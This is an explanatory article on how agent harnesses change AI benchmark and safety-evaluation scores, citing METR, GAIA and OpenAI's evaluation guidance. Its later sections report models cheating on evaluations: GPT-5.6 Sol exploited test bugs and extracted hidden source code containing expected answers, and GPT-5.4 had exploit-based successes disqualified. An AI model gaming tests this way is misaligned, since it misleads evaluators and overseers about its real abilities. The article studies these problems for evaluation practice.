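METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before one is carried out.

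METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the ReAct and Triframe harnesses with the companies' own products. METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times to see which harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

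The same model gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench. How much a harness helps depends on what the alternative lacks, and METR's own harnesses already suited the models. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the METR harness that was probably stronger for that model. Claude Code and Codex may also have been at a disadvantage because people usually check in on them as they work. METR's test was fully automated, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user to respond.

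Harnesses can produce similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. But one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on success rates.

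### Why does the effect depend on the task?

A harness that drops reasoning between turns doesn't affect scores on single-turn tests, but in a long interactive task a weak harness can lower the score at many more points.

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time in a good harness and 97% of the time in a poor one, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a one-step task, the difference is 2 points. On a 50-step task, the model succeeds 61% of the time in the good harness and 22% in the poor one, a difference of 39 points. With 200 steps, the rates are 13% and 0.2%, a smaller gap because the task is too hard in either harness.

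Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, offers some evidence for this pattern. GAIA asks questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and its Level 2 questions are harder than those at Level 1. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, and registered the predictions in advance. The gap between the best and worst harness was:

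| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 points | 20 points |

A software fault spoiled many of the Opus runs. Without those, Opus's gap was 3 points at Level 1 and 28 at Level 2. Haiku doesn't fit the pattern, so difficulty can't be the only factor. At Level 2, Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, gained the most from the more structured harnesses, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. All models ran with reasoning turned off, so the study covers how a harness organises work but not whether it keeps private reasoning. One harness also had different tools from the other two.

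Keeping a model's earlier reasoning has also raised scores on other benchmarks, though the gains vary. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, found that it helped most in deep web search and software engineering, where a model has to plan over many steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found gains of only 2–5% on a multi-turn test of tool use.

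### What can go wrong in a safety evaluation?

AI companies and outside testers also use long agent tasks to test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 and investigated, but a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, so people have less reason to look for a fault in the harness. If a poor harness hides a model's hacking ability, the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

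Two months before its ARC-AGI-3 post, OpenAI warned evaluators that test settings can make a model seem less capable than it is. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of avoidable underestimation "a measurement failure". Its example is GPT-5.5, which did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction. The playbook also cites an AISI test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

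OpenAI therefore advises outside evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". METR describes how Sol behaved in METR's own ReAct harness but gives no separate score for Codex, so it's unclear from its report whether following the guide would have made Sol look more capable.

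Cheating was a bigger source of uncertainty. Sol exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believes the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have changed Sol's behaviour as well as its measured ability.

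METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Should evaluators follow OpenAI's advice?

In July, OpenAI advised people comparing models to rely on evaluations that use its production settings. This is good advice for someone choosing a product. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably (0.94 to 0.99 on their scale), but rank the underlying models less reliably (0.15 to 0.84).

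The drawback is that the company being tested can influence how it is tested. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that customising a harness for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means adjusting the setup until the score goes up. After OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores help its marketing (Fortune, 2026). These concerns are a reason for caution, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI did anything improper.

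It is also unclear which features count as production settings. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to use the two memory features, to divide work among several agents, and to write code that controls its tools. Customers can turn on all of these in the API. If a fair test has to match real use, OpenAI's argument seems to cover the other features too, although ARC Prize excludes tools from its official tests.

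OpenAI's advice in May was more balanced. It recommended that controlled comparisons use one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance, and cited METR's approach as a good example. But it also suggested its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents. Competitors could reasonably object, since CAIS found that GPT models consistently score higher in Codex than in Terminus-2.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a harness from a neutral party can also help some models and hinder others. It is therefore best to test each model both in a shared harness and with its provider's settings, as ARC Prize now does. The evaluator should run both tests, give every provider the same chance to specify its settings, and fix those settings before anyone sees the scores.

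### What should a report disclose?

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. For a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, a report should include at least seven details. OpenAI's July post gives most of them:

| Detail | Why readers need it | OpenAI's July post |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Opus 4.5 scored 42% or 78% on CORE-Bench depending on the harness | Describes the harness but includes no code |
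| API | Chat Completions drops reasoning that the Responses API can keep | Responses API |
| Reasoning effort | More effort can raise both the score and the cost | Max |
| Memory settings | They determine what the model knows about its earlier play | Retained reasoning and compaction, with a limit of 175,000 tokens |
| Set of games | Scores on different sets are not directly comparable | The public set |
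| Number of runs | A single run may be unusually good or bad | Not given |
| Cost | Similar scores can require very different amounts of computing | Not given |

In its own playbook, OpenAI recommends reporting several of these details, including the number of attempts and the cost. It also recommends reporting limits on turns and time, and how evaluators dealt with cheating. Decisions about cheating can change results substantially. In METR's test of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that the model had achieved by exploiting the test.
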